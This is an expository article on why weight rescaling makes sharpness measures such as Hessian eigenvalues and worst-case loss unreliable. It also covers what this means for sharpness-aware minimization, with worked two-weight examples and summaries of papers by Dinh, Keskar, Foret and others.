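# Why weight scale makes sharpness measures unreliable, and what follows for sharpness-aware training

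## Sharpness, flat minima and sharpness-aware minimization

A neural network computes its output from an input and a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training is the search for good weights. An image classifier outputs one score per class, and a loss function turns those scores into a penalty that is lower when the correct class gets a higher probability. The average penalty over the training images is the training loss. Gradient descent lowers this loss by repeatedly computing the gradient, a vector of the loss's slope along each weight, and moving the weights a short way in the opposite direction. Most training uses a random batch of examples at each step, which makes the method stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

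For a given architecture and training set, the loss L(w) depends only on w, the vector of all the weights. Researchers picture this function as a landscape, with one horizontal direction per weight and the loss as the height. A minimum is a point from which no small move lowers the loss. Large networks have many minima that fit the training data almost perfectly but perform quite differently on new data. The generalization gap is the difference between the error on new data and the error on the training data. Sharpness is how fast the loss rises when the weights move a little away from a minimum, and it is one proposed explanation of why some minima have smaller gaps than others. A minimum with low sharpness is called flat.

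### Why flat minima should generalize

The simplest argument for flat minima is geometric. The loss landscape for new data differs slightly from the one for the training data. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) gives the intuition that a flat minimum should still have low loss after such a change. The same change may raise the loss much more at a sharp minimum.

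An older argument for flat minima is based on the number of bits needed to describe the weights. *Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays roughly constant. Suppose a sender must transmit the trained weights to a receiver, and each weight has a tolerance Δ, the distance it can move before the network's outputs change noticeably. The sender halves the interval of possible values for a weight, writes a 1 or a 0 for the half that contains the weight, and repeats until the remaining interval fits inside the tolerance. Doubling a weight's tolerance therefore saves about one bit. Over all the weights, the message length is, up to a constant, the sum of −log Δ, so it shrinks as the volume of the box formed by the tolerances grows. The principle of minimum description length holds that models with shorter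 descriptions overfit less, so flat minima should generalize.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber built a training algorithm on this idea and tried it on a noisy two-class problem with 200 training points, where no classifier can get below 9.27% error. Ten ordinary networks finished between 1.10 and 1.37 percentage points above that minimum. Ten networks trained for flatness from the same starting weights finished between 0.00 and 0.25 points above it. The algorithm also switched off all but one of the 20 hidden units, so the flatter networks were also effectively much smaller.

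The evidence that revived the hypothesis for deep networks concerned batch size. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches of a tenth of the training set. Both versions fitted the training data about equally well. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes, their deeper convolutional network reached 99.1% training accuracy and 63.1% test accuracy with small batches, against 99.6% and 57.8% with large ones. The generalization gap was thus about 36 points in one case and 42 in the other. (Keskar and colleagues use "generalization gap" for something else, the loss of test accuracy in going from small to large batches.)

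They then searched a small box around each solution, wider along larger weights, for the highest training loss, and expressed the rise as a percentage of one plus the loss at the centre. For the same network, the rise was 13% with small batches and 422% with large ones. In all six networks the large-batch solution was sharper, by factors of roughly 9 to 220. They attributed this to noise. A gradient from a small batch is a rough estimate, they reasoned, and its errors knock the weights out of narrow valleys but not wide ones.

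The correlation between sharpness and poor generalization is striking but loose. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the large-batch network was about 170 times sharper than the small-batch one but lost only 0.2 points of test accuracy, while the shallower CIFAR-100 network was 9 times sharper and lost 3 points. When Keskar and colleagues added randomly flipped, rotated and shifted copies of the training images, large-batch training of a deep network on CIFAR-10 (the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100) reached 90.3% accuracy, against 89.8% for small-batch training. Its sharpness was still 469, compared with 9 for the small-batch network trained without the extra images, so a sharp minimum could evidently generalize as well as a flat one.

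### Measures of sharpness

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) formally defines three kinds of sharpness measure that recur in the literature.

Flatness can be defined as the volume of the largest connected region around a minimum in which the loss stays within a small, fixed tolerance of its value at the minimum. This is one reading of Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's definition.

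**Curvature.** The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, with one row and one column per weight. For any direction u of length 1, the number uᵀHu is the curvature of the loss along u. The largest eigenvalue of H, λmax, is the curvature along the most sharply curved direction. The trace of H, the sum of its eigenvalues, is the total curvature over all directions. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) notes that λmax remains the common working measure of sharpness.

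**Worst loss within a ball.** Choose a radius ρ and look for the highest loss at any point within distance ρ of the weights. The sharpness is the rise above the loss at the centre:

S(w, ρ) = max L(w + ε) − L(w), over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

Here ε is a perturbation added to the weight vector, and ‖ε‖ is its length. Keskar and colleagues' box search is a variant of this measure. Dinh and colleagues also divide the rise in loss by 1 + L(w), which makes little difference when the training loss is near zero.

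A Taylor expansion ties the worst loss to the curvature. For small ε, with g the gradient at w,

L(w + ε) ≈ L(w) + gᵀε + ½ εᵀHε

At a minimum the gradient is zero and the middle term disappears. Write ε as ρu, where u has length 1. The rise in loss is then ½ρ²uᵀHu, and it is greatest when u points along the eigenvector belonging to λmax. Hence

S(w, ρ) ≈ ½ρ²λmax

with an error of order ρ³. If the perturbation has length ρ but a random direction, the average rise is instead ρ²/(2k) times the trace, where k is the number of weights. The two can differ enormously. Keskar and colleagues found that around their large-batch solutions the loss climbed steeply only within a small subspace, around 5% of the dimensions, and was fairly flat elsewhere, so a random step would usually miss the steep directions.

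Away from a minimum, the gradient term dominates. A small step of length ρ can then raise the loss by at most about ρ‖g‖, so S(w, ρ) mostly reflects the slope. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that worst-case sharpness at a small radius therefore captures a different property of the landscape depending on whether training has reached a minimum. All these measures also depend on how large the weights are, because they use distance in the weights' raw units.

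### Sharpness-aware minimization

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020) introduced SAM, a training method that aims to minimize the highest loss within distance ρ of the weights, L(w) + S(w, ρ), plus the usual weight-decay penalty, a multiple of ‖w‖². Finding the true maximum at every step would take far too much computation, so SAM approximates it. One update goes as follows.

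1. Draw a batch of examples and compute the gradient g of its loss at the current weights w.
2. Form the perturbation ε = ρg/‖g‖. It points uphill, and its length is exactly ρ however large or small the gradient is.
3. Compute a second gradient, g′, at the shifted point w + ε.
4. Go back to w and apply the second gradient there: the new weights are w − ηg′, where η is the learning rate.

The price is two gradient computations per update in place of one.

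Step 2 treats the loss as linear near w. Under this approximation, the rise in loss is gᵀε, and the ε of length at most ρ that maximizes it is exactly ρg/‖g‖. Because ε depends on w, the true derivative of L(w + ε) also contains a term with the Hessian, which SAM drops in step 3. When Foret and colleagues kept that term in one trial, test error got worse, for reasons they could not explain.

So SAM actually evaluates the loss one step up the gradient. Expanding that loss shows what the step picks up:

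L(w + ρg/‖g‖) ≈ L(w) + ρ‖g‖ + ½ρ² gᵀHg/‖g‖²

The last term contains the curvature along the gradient, which need not be close to λmax. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius* that the middle term, the gradient norm, dominates for most of training, and that the curvature term becomes comparable only late, when gradients are small. The two terms are equal when ‖g‖ is ρ/2 times the curvature along g, which gives a gradient norm of 0.6 at ρ = 0.05 and a curvature of 24.

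The shortcut breaks down exactly at a minimum, where g is zero and g/‖g‖ is undefined. SAM still flattens minima because of how it behaves near them. In *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, Wen, Ma and Li (2022) proved that when every step uses the full training set, the gradient gradually lines up with the eigenvector of λmax, after which the updates reduce λmax. They also proved that SAM reduces the trace instead when each batch is a single example. Both results assume a very small radius and learning rate, and minima that form a continuous surface along which the weights can drift. Ordinary training does not closely match these assumptions, and Wen and colleagues note that the alignment need not hold for the intermediate batch sizes people use.

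SAM updates the weights at w using g′, the gradient at w + ε, and it is not obvious why this should help. Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, plotted the loss around the weights of networks during SAM training and found that, from w, g′ points more directly towards the highest loss in the neighbourhood than g does. Stepping against g′ therefore moves the weights more directly away from the worst nearby point. The match between g′ and the direction of highest loss is often rough, and they found that it can get worse when SAM takes several uphill steps before computing g′.

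Foret and colleagues had already tested whether a better search for the maximum improves results. On CIFAR-10, at the end of training, five uphill steps found a rise in training error about 13 times as large as one step did (2.26 against 0.17). One step therefore gives a poor estimate of the worst point near convergence, but the test error was 2.77% with either number of steps. On CIFAR-100, five steps lowered the error slightly, from 16.72% to 16.60%.

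The gains over ordinary training were larger. On CIFAR-100, the test error of a standard wide residual network, an image classifier with shortcut connections between its layers, fell from 18.8% with SGD to 16.5% with SAM. On ImageNet, a much larger benchmark, the 152-layer ResNet reached 18.4% error with SAM, compared with 20.3% at best without it. SAM's doubled computation does not account for these gains. The CIFAR-100 runs without SAM could use twice as many passes over the data, and on ImageNet the same ResNet reached 18.5% after 200 passes with SAM, compared with 20.9% after 400 passes without it. SAM also lowered the curvature. In a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10, λmax at the end of training was about 24 without SAM and 1.0 with it. By the formula ½ρ²λmax, a worst-case step of length 0.05 would raise the loss by 0.03 in the first network and by about 0.001 in the second.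 These results do not establish that the lower curvature caused the better accuracy.

### The generalization bound behind SAM

Foret and colleagues motivated SAM with a theorem. Let n be the number of training examples and k the number of weights. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, the expected loss on new data is at most

L(w) + S(w, ρ) + √( [ k log(1 + (‖w‖²/ρ²)(1 + √(log n / k))²) + 4 log(n/δ) + 8 log(6n + 3k) ] / (n − 1) )

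The theorem assumes that adding random noise to the weights does not, on average, lower the loss on new data. Foret and colleagues expect this to hold for a finished network, though not for arbitrary weights. The proof first bounds the average loss under such noise, then replaces the average with the maximum over the ball. Wen and colleagues observe that the theory therefore supports minimizing average sharpness more directly than minimizing the worst-case sharpness that SAM targets.

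The bound gives no numerical guarantee for networks of realistic size. The proof shows that the right-hand side exceeds 1 once ‖w‖² is greater than ρ²(exp(4n/k) − 1). With a hundred weights per training example, this happens when ‖w‖ passes about ρ/5. At ρ = 0.05 that threshold is 0.01, far below the norm of any useful network. Andriushchenko and colleagues argue more generally that the appearance of sharpness in a bound is not by itself informative about practice.

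The form of the bound is more useful than its value. A larger radius raises S(w, ρ), because the ball includes points with higher loss, but lowers the square-root term. The radius enters that term only through the ratio ‖w‖²/ρ². A radius of 0.05 around weights of norm 10 gives the same square-root term as a radius of 0.5 around weights of norm 100, so a radius is large or small in the bound only relative to the weight norm.

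SAM does not keep this ratio. Foret and colleagues thought the exact form of the square-root term depended too much on the details of the proof, so they replaced it with ordinary weight decay. The ball's radius is then a fixed length, the same for weights of norm 10 and of norm 100. They chose the radius by trying six values between 0.01 and 0.5, and recommended 0.05 as a default. The search gave 0.01 for the networks they trained on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and 0.2 for a PyramidNet, another residual design, on CIFAR-100.

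## How rescaling the weights changes sharpness but not the function

Many networks apply the rectified linear unit (ReLU), φ(z) = max(z, 0), to the output of each layer. It keeps positive numbers and replaces negative numbers with zero. Multiplying its input by any positive α multiplies its output by α, so φ(αz) = αφ(z). Dinh and colleagues' 2017 argument against the usual sharpness measures starts from this property, called non-negative homogeneity.

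Consider a network with one hidden layer, y = φ(xθ1)θ2. Here x is the input as a row of numbers, θ1 is the matrix of weights from the inputs to the hidden neurons, and θ2 is the matrix of weights from the hidden neurons to the outputs. Multiply every weight in θ1 by α and divide every weight in θ2 by α. Then

φ(x · αθ1) · θ2/α = αφ(xθ1) · θ2/α = φ(xθ1)θ2

The ReLU passes the factor α on to the second layer, where 1/α cancels it. The rescaling moves the network in weight space but leaves its output the same for every input, so the training loss, test error and generalization gap are unchanged. The map (θ1, θ2) → (αθ1, θ2/α) is the simplest function-preserving rescaling. It also works for the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small slope instead of setting them to zero.

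Each hidden neuron can have its own rescaling factor, which multiplies the weights coming into that neuron and divides the weights going out of it. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (Dong and Cheng, 2026) describes how a hidden layer of m neurons has m independent rescalings. A layer of 1,000 neurons therefore has a 1,000-dimensional set of weight settings that all compute the same function.

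### How the Hessian changes

Since rescaling does not affect the loss, L(θ1, θ2) = L(αθ1, θ2/α) for all weights. Differentiating both sides shows how the slopes at the two points are related. At the rescaled point, the gradient along the first-layer weights is 1/α times what it was, and the gradient along the second-layer weights is α times what it was. Differentiating once more gives the rule for the Hessian:

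H′ = DHD

D is a diagonal matrix with entries 1/α for first-layer weights and α for second-layer weights. Rescaling multiplies the curvature along each first-layer weight by 1/α² and along each second-layer weight by α². The mixed derivatives between the two layers do not change.

Rescaling the weights changes sharpness because the Hessian measures the effect of a step of fixed length. A step of 0.01 changes a weight of 10 by 0.1% but a weight of 0.1 by 10%, so the loss changes more when the weight is small.

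Let T1 be the sum of the curvatures along the first-layer weights before rescaling, and T2 the sum along the second-layer weights. The trace of the rescaled Hessian is then

T1/α² + α²T2

At a minimum where both sums are positive, this grows without limit as α goes to zero or infinity, so the family of equivalent networks has no sharpest member. It is smallest when α⁴ = T1/T2, where it equals 2√(T1T2), and that α gives the flattest network in the family.

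### An example with two weights

The smallest case has one weight per layer. Let the network be y = w1w2x, with a single training example x = 1 whose correct output is 1, and use half the squared error as the loss:

L = ½(w1w2 − 1)²

The loss is zero wherever w1w2 = 1, which is a curve in the plane of the two weights. Points such as (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (10, 0.1) lie on this curve, and the network computes y = x at all of them.

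The second derivative of L is w2² along w1 and w1² along w2, and the mixed derivative is 2w1w2 − 1, which equals 1 on the curve. The determinant of the Hessian there is w1²w2² − 1 = 0, so one eigenvalue is zero. The other must equal the trace:

λmax = w1² + w2²

This is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). The rule H′ = DHD gives the same result. With α = 10, the curvatures of 1 and 1 at the first point become 0.01 and 100 at the second.

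The difference is just as large for the worst loss within a ball. With radius ρ = 0.05, the steepest step from (1, 1) raises the loss by about 0.0026. The steepest step from (10, 0.1) is almost entirely along w2. It changes the product w1w2 from 1 to 1.5 and raises the loss by 0.125, about 50 times as much. The zero eigenvalue belongs to the direction along the curve, in which the weights can move without changing the function.

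The formula extends to larger models. Wang, Chen and colleagues proved in *Large Learning Rate Tames Homogeneity* (2021) that λmax is ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² at a minimum when the two weights are vectors x and y whose product must match a target number. For a chain of several weights whose product must be 1, λmax is the sum of 1/w² over the weights. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2025) proves that the balanced minimum, where all layers are equally large, is the flattest in networks of this kind.

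### The results for ReLU networks

Dinh and colleagues used rescaling against each of the three types of measure that they had defined.

The volume of the low-loss region around a minimum is infinite for every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, as long as neither weight matrix is zero. In a small enough box around the minimum, the loss stays within the tolerance. Suppose the first layer has at least as many weights as the second. Rescaling by α > 1 then maps the box onto a region with at least the same volume and exactly the same losses. If α is large enough, the new region does not overlap the old one. Repeating the step gives infinitely many separate regions, and since α can vary continuously, a path of low loss connects them all. In the two-weight example, the region is a strip along the curve w1w2 = 1. If the tolerance allows w1w2 to range from 0.9 to 1.1, the strip gains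 an area of about 0.46 every time w1 grows tenfold, without limit. Because the volume is infinite for all these minima, it cannot rank them by flatness.

Counting bits, as Hochreiter and Schmidhuber did, leads to a different problem. Their message length depends on each weight's tolerance, and rescaling multiplies the tolerances in one layer by α and divides those in the other by α. In a network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, doubling the 78,400 first-layer weights and halving the 1,000 second-layer weights shortens the message by 77,400 bits without changing the function.

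Rescaling can make the largest Hessian eigenvalue, λmax, arbitrarily large. If the Hessian at a minimum is not zero, at least one of its diagonal entries is positive. Suppose this entry, γ, belongs to a first-layer weight. Rescaling turns it into γ/α², and λmax is never smaller than a diagonal entry, so choosing α² < γ/M makes λmax greater than any chosen number M. The trace at a minimum is at least as large as λmax, so it also exceeds M. So if one minimum generalizes better than another, rescaling the better one can produce a minimum that generalizes equally well and is sharper than both.

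In deep networks, rescaling can make the loss steep in many directions at once. A network with K weight matrices keeps its function if the factors that multiply the matrices have a product of 1. We can therefore divide every matrix except the smallest by β and multiply the smallest by β to the power K − 1. Curvature along all the shrunken weights then rises by a factor of β². Let r be the number of nonzero eigenvalues of the Hessian and n the number of weights in the smallest matrix. Deleting that matrix's rows and columns from the Hessian leaves a block with at least r − n nonzero eigenvalues, all of which grow by a factor of β². The full Hessian has at least as many large eigenvalues as the block. With 50,000 nonzero eigenvalues and 1,000 weights in the smallest matrix, a large enough β raises at least 49,000 eigenvalues above any chosen value.

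When sharpness is measured as the worst loss within a ball of radius ρ, Dinh and colleagues shrink the first layer until its norm is ρ. The ball around the rescaled network then contains a point where all first-layer weights are zero. At that point the network gives the same output for every input, so the maximum loss in the ball is at least the loss of the best constant prediction. For a classifier with ten equally common classes, that is about 2.3 under the usual logarithmic loss. In the two-weight example with ρ = 0.05, the equivalent network is (0.05, 20), and its ball includes (0, 20), where the loss is ½. The box that Keskar and colleagues searched has a fixed minimum width along every weight, so it also contains a point with zero first-layer weights once that layer has been shrunk enough.

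Keskar and colleagues also used a variant that searches only the subspace spanned by a few randomly chosen directions. Dinh and colleagues could not construct a counterexample to this measure for ordinary ReLU networks. That is weak evidence in its favour, because for a small radius the average rise in loss over random directions is proportional to the trace of the Hessian, which rescaling can raise without limit.

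### Rescaling and reparametrization

A rescaling symmetry moves a network to another point in the same weight space, with the same loss function. Reparametrization describes the same set of functions in a second space with different coordinates and its own version of the loss, and it can change curvature even where the network has no symmetry. Papers on flatness often treat the two problems together, but Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023) separate them in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*.

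If a smooth, invertible map θ = g(η) gives the weights in terms of new coordinates η, the Hessian H at a minimum becomes JᵀHJ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of g. For example, suppose a loss depends on a single weight w and has two minima, at w = 1 and w = 3, both with curvature 1. If we write w = η² with η > 0, the derivative of the map is 2η, so the curvature at each minimum is multiplied by 4η², or 4w. It becomes 4 at the first minimum and 12 at the second. The functions and their losses are unchanged, but the second minimum is now three times as sharp as the first. Dinh and colleagues give maps that alter the relative flatness of any finite number of minima.

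Weight normalization, a reparametrization used in practice, writes a weight vector as w = s·v/‖v‖, where s sets the length and v sets only the direction. Multiplying v by any positive number leaves w unchanged, so the reparametrization adds a rescaling that w itself did not have. The curvature with respect to v is proportional to 1/‖v‖². Rescaling v can therefore make any minimum arbitrarily sharp or flat with respect to v without changing the function.

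Kristiadi and colleagues show that reparametrization doesn't change sharpness if the definition of distance changes along with the coordinates. Measuring sharpness by the eigenvalues of the Hessian H assumes that distance in weight space is Euclidean. Translating that distance into the new coordinates gives a matrix G, called the metric, and the eigenvalues of G⁻¹H are the same in both coordinate systems. In the square-root example, G is 4w, and dividing by it returns the curvatures of 4 and 12 to 1.

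This does not solve the rescaling problem. The points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are in the same space with the same Euclidean metric, and their largest eigenvalues are still 2 and 100. Kristiadi and colleagues leave symmetries to future work. A measure that gives all equivalent weight settings the same value needs a different construction. For example, *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) defines flatness on the set of functions that remains after merging equivalent settings.

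### Rescalings in ResNets and vision transformers

Modern networks, which are more complex than plain stacks of ReLU layers, also have many rescalings that leave the function unchanged, and most of these involve normalization layers. BatchNorm standardizes each feature using its mean and standard deviation over a batch of examples, and LayerNorm does the same over the features of one example. Both then multiply the standardized values by a learned scale and add a learned shift.

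Vision transformers cut an image into patches and represent each patch as a vector. Their attention layers multiply these vectors by one weight matrix to get "queries" and by another to get "keys". The products of queries and keys determine how much information each patch takes from the others.

Andriushchenko and colleagues went through the standard blocks of both architectures and found the following rescalings.

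| Network | Weights to multiply by α | Weights to divide by α | Same function? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | BatchNorm's scale and shift | The convolution after the next ReLU | Yes |
| ResNet | A convolution followed by BatchNorm | None | Yes |
| Vision transformer | LayerNorm's scale and shift | The next linear layer | Yes |
| Vision transformer | Query weights | Key weights | Yes |
| Vision transformer | First linear layer of a block | Second linear layer, after a GELU | Approximately |
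| Vision transformer | The linear layer before the first LayerNorm | None | Yes |

The two rows with no other weights to divide are scale-invariant layers, where normalization removes the factor. The norm of their weights can change during training without changing the function, even if nothing else changes to compensate.

The GELU is a smooth relative of the ReLU that multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Doubling the first linear layer and halving the second has almost no effect where z is large. At z = 3 the result changes by about 0.1%, but at z = 1 it rises from 0.84 to 0.98. A large rescaling across a GELU therefore changes the function, and H′ = DHD holds only approximately.

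Attention weights can be changed in more ways than the table shows without changing the function. The attention scores depend only on the product of the query matrix and the transposed key matrix, so they stay the same if the query matrix is multiplied by any invertible matrix A and the transposed key matrix by its inverse. Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024) point out this symmetry for matrix factorizations in general in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*. For an attention head with 64-dimensional queries, A has 4,096 entries, whereas the rescaling in the table has a single factor. The Hessian's eigenvalues stay the same if A is a rotation but change if A stretches some directions and shrinks others. *Generalizing the Geometry of Model Merging Through Frechet Averages* (2026) cites work by da Silva and colleagues that corrects sharpness for this larger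 symmetry.

### Whether training reaches unbalanced weights

One objection is that nobody trains a network and then multiplies one layer by 10. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) argues that although one can construct pathological sharp minima that generalize well, sharpness correlates strongly with test error in the landscapes that arise in practice. The strength of this objection depends on where training ends up among networks that compute the same function.

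**Gradient flow.** Consider first the idealized case of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, which researchers call gradient flow. The loss is constant along the direction in which rescaling moves the weights, so the gradient has no component in that direction. *Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) includes a short proof for any smooth symmetry. In the two-weight example the rescaling direction is (w1, −w2), and hence

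w1 · ∂L/∂w1 − w2 · ∂L/∂w2 = 0

Under gradient flow, each weight changes at a rate equal to minus the partial derivative of the loss L with respect to that weight. The rate of change of w1² − w2² is then −2(w1 ∂L/∂w1 − w2 ∂L/∂w2), which is zero because the rescaling leaves the loss unchanged, so w1² − w2² keeps its initial value throughout training.

Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved that in deep networks with ReLU, leaky ReLU or linear activations, the squared norm of each hidden neuron's incoming weights minus the squared norm of its outgoing weights is constant. Summing over the neurons shows that the difference between the squared norms of neighbouring layers is also constant, and this layer version holds for convolutional networks as well.

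The difference between the squared weights is 0 at (1, 1) and 99.99 at (10, 0.1). Gradient flow keeps this difference constant, so it can reach the second point only from a start where the difference is already 99.99, which requires a first weight of about 10 or more. If both weights start small and positive, training ends close to (1, 1). Du and colleagues use this to explain why layers of trained networks usually have similar sizes, since common initialization schemes begin with small differences.

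Training takes finite steps, which adds a limit on sharpness. For a single weight near a minimum with curvature a, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηa. If a is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so the weight overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) derives this and extends it to many weights, where the condition applies to λmax. Gradient descent cannot settle where λmax exceeds 2/η, except in the unlikely case that it lands exactly on the minimum.

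The learning rate limit is η = 2/2 = 1 at (1, 1) and 2/100.01, or about 0.02, at (10, 0.1). At a learning rate of 0.1, a small error in the steepest direction shrinks by 20% per step at the first point, but at the second it grows ninefold and changes sign with each step.

When this happens, the weights can move to a flatter minimum instead of diverging. Wang and colleagues proved that in the example with two vectors and a target of 1, gradient descent converges from almost every start if η is at most the smaller of 1/3 and 4/(‖x‖² + ‖y‖² + 4), computed at the start. It then ends at a minimum with λmax no greater than 2/η. For a start near (10, 0.1), the condition allows learning rates up to about 0.038, and a rate of 0.03 leads to a minimum with λmax of at most 67. The final λmax can be far below this bound. In one of their runs, the two vectors started with norms of 18 and 0.09, and η was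 0.0122. The distance between them shrank from 18.0 to 0.015, so λmax fell from about 324 to about 2.

Finite steps also prevent gradient descent from conserving the imbalance w1² − w2² exactly. If r = w1w2 − 1 is the current error in the two-weight example, one step with learning rate η multiplies the imbalance by exactly 1 − η²r². The imbalance shrinks as long as ηr is between −1 and 1 and not zero. It shrinks very slowly when the learning rate is small, and it stops shrinking once the network fits the data, because r is then zero.

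These facts rule out extreme rescalings at ordinary learning rates, but they still allow large differences in sharpness. At η = 0.01, the limit on λmax is 200, and gradient descent can converge to either (1, 1) or (10, 0.1). Both solutions are stable and compute the same function, but their λmax differs by a factor of 50. That is as large as many of the differences in sharpness that Keskar and colleagues found between small-batch and large-batch solutions.

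Full-batch gradient descent also does not tend towards the flattest minimum available. Cohen and colleagues found that λmax keeps rising during training until it reaches 2/η, then hovers at or just above that value, which they called the edge of stability. When they trained a VGG-type image classifier on CIFAR-10 with steps small enough to approximate gradient flow, λmax rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, derives from the update rule why the curvature moves towards 2/η from arbitrary starting points.

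Kreisler, Nacson and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Descent Monotonically Decreases the Sharpness of Gradient Flow Solutions*, studied the two-weight loss extended to longer chains of weights. With four weights and η = 0.2, training ended with λmax slightly below the limit of 2/η = 10, although the balanced minimum of that chain has λmax = 4. Final sharpness in such runs depends mostly on the learning rate. It also depends on momentum, which adds part of the previous update to the current one. The standard momentum setting of 0.9 raises the limit for a quadratic loss from 2/η to 3.8/η.

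**Gradient noise and weight decay.** SGD's gradients vary from batch to batch. Ziyin and colleagues proved that this noise breaks the conservation law and pushes the weights along the rescaling direction towards a single equilibrium, which does not depend on the starting point. For the simplest case of two weights, w1 and w2, *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives the equilibrium as w1² = w2². Weight decay acts in the same direction by shrinking any difference between the squared norms. In the two-weight example, its penalty is a multiple of w1² + w2², which equals λmax on the curve of minima, so weight decay directly favours the flattest solution.

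This is the best support for the reply. If SGD with weight decay brings each network close to one particular member of its family, the arbitrary choice of scale matters much less. But the drift caused by noise is slower for small learning rates and large batches, so a run can finish before reaching equilibrium. Some of the extra sharpness of large-batch networks could come from less balanced layers, though this is a conjecture.

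The equilibrium also need not be flat. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, solved a model of a deep linear network whose training labels contain random errors. If the errors are equally large in all output dimensions, SGD converges to the flattest of the equivalent minima. If they are larger in some dimensions than in others, it converges to a sharper one, and the sharpness grows without bound as the errors become more uneven. This happens because SGD tends toward minima where the gradient varies least between batches, and these are the flattest only when the errors are even. Xu and colleagues saw the same trend in small ReLU networks, recurrent networks and transformers. When they switched from SGD to full-batch gradient descent partway through training, the sharpening stopped.

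### What remains of the flat-minimum hypothesis

Under the usual measures, a sharper minimum does not always generalize worse, since the weights (10, 0.1) and (1, 1) differ in sharpness but make the same prediction for every input. Among networks trained in the same way, the flatter ones may still generalize better. The rescaling argument does not contradict the correlation that Keskar and colleagues found, and it does not show that differences in weight scale produced it. But it is hard to interpret differences in sharpness between networks trained with different learning rates, batch sizes or weight decay, because each of these settings can change the balance between layers, and with it the sharpness, without a corresponding change in the function.

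In a plain ReLU network, low sharpness is also more informative than high sharpness. Rescaling two layers against each other cannot bring the trace below 2√(T1T2), which is the same for all members of the family. A small trace therefore shows that the function has a flat representation, while a large one may only mean that the layers are out of balance. With scale-invariant layers, even a small trace proves little, because scaling up their weights flattens the loss along those weights without limit.

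## What a fixed perturbation radius does during training

SAM's perturbation has the same length ρ whether the weights are large or small. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore receive different updates from the same batch, and the differences add up over thousands of steps. The outcome depends on the balance between layers that can be rescaled against each other, and on the weight norm in scale-invariant layers.

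### A starting point where SAM stops

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, give an example with two weights and the loss

L = |w1 · ReLU(w2) − 0.04|

The loss is zero on the curve w1w2 = 0.04 with w2 positive. Where w2 is negative, the ReLU outputs zero and the loss is 0.04. The SAM runs used ρ = 0.05 and started from (0.2, 0.05) and (0.3, 0.033). The products of the weights are 0.0100 and 0.0099, so the two starting networks compute almost the same function. The second is roughly the first with w1 multiplied by 1.5 and w2 divided by 1.5.

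At both points the gradient is (−w2, −w1), and the first SAM step works out as follows.

| | Start (0.2, 0.05) | Start (0.3, 0.033) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.0300 | 0.0301 |
| Gradient | (−0.05, −0.2) | (−0.033, −0.3) |
| Perturbation of length 0.05 | (−0.0121, −0.0485) | (−0.0055, −0.0497) |
| Shifted point | (0.1879, 0.0015) | (0.2945, −0.0167) |
| Gradient at the shifted point | (−0.0015, −0.1879) | (0, 0) |

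From the first start, the shifted w2 is still just above zero. The gradient there is almost entirely along w2, so the update increases w2, and training continues to the curve of minima. From the second start, the shifted w2 is negative, and small changes in either weight there leave the loss at 0.04. The gradient is therefore zero, and the weights never change. Plain gradient descent does not get stuck here, because it uses the gradient at the weights themselves. With the product held at 0.01, raising w1 from 0.2 to 0.206 is enough to push the shifted w2 below zero.

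Kwon and colleagues' Adaptive SAM (ASAM) scales the perturbation of each weight by that weight's size. In this example its perturbation is −(ρ/√2)(w1, w2), which shrinks both weights by the same percentage. At ρ = 0.05, they shrink by 3.5% from either start. ASAM fails here only if ρ is at least √2 (about 1.41), whatever the weights are.

This example is extreme because it has only two weights and a single target. In a large network, the perturbation spreads over millions of weights and each batch gives a different gradient, so training is unlikely to stop completely. A milder effect is plausible, in which a hidden neuron with small incoming weights is inactive at the shifted point for every example in the batch and so receives no gradient in that step.

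### How layers share one radius

SAM has one radius for the whole network, and the gradient determines how much of it each layer gets. Huang, Deng and Pang (2026), in *Gradient-Energy Guided Block-Wise Perturbations for Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, write the split out explicitly. If g is the full gradient and g_b the part that belongs to layer b, the perturbation of that layer has length

r_b = ρ‖g_b‖/‖g‖

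The squares of these lengths add up to ρ².

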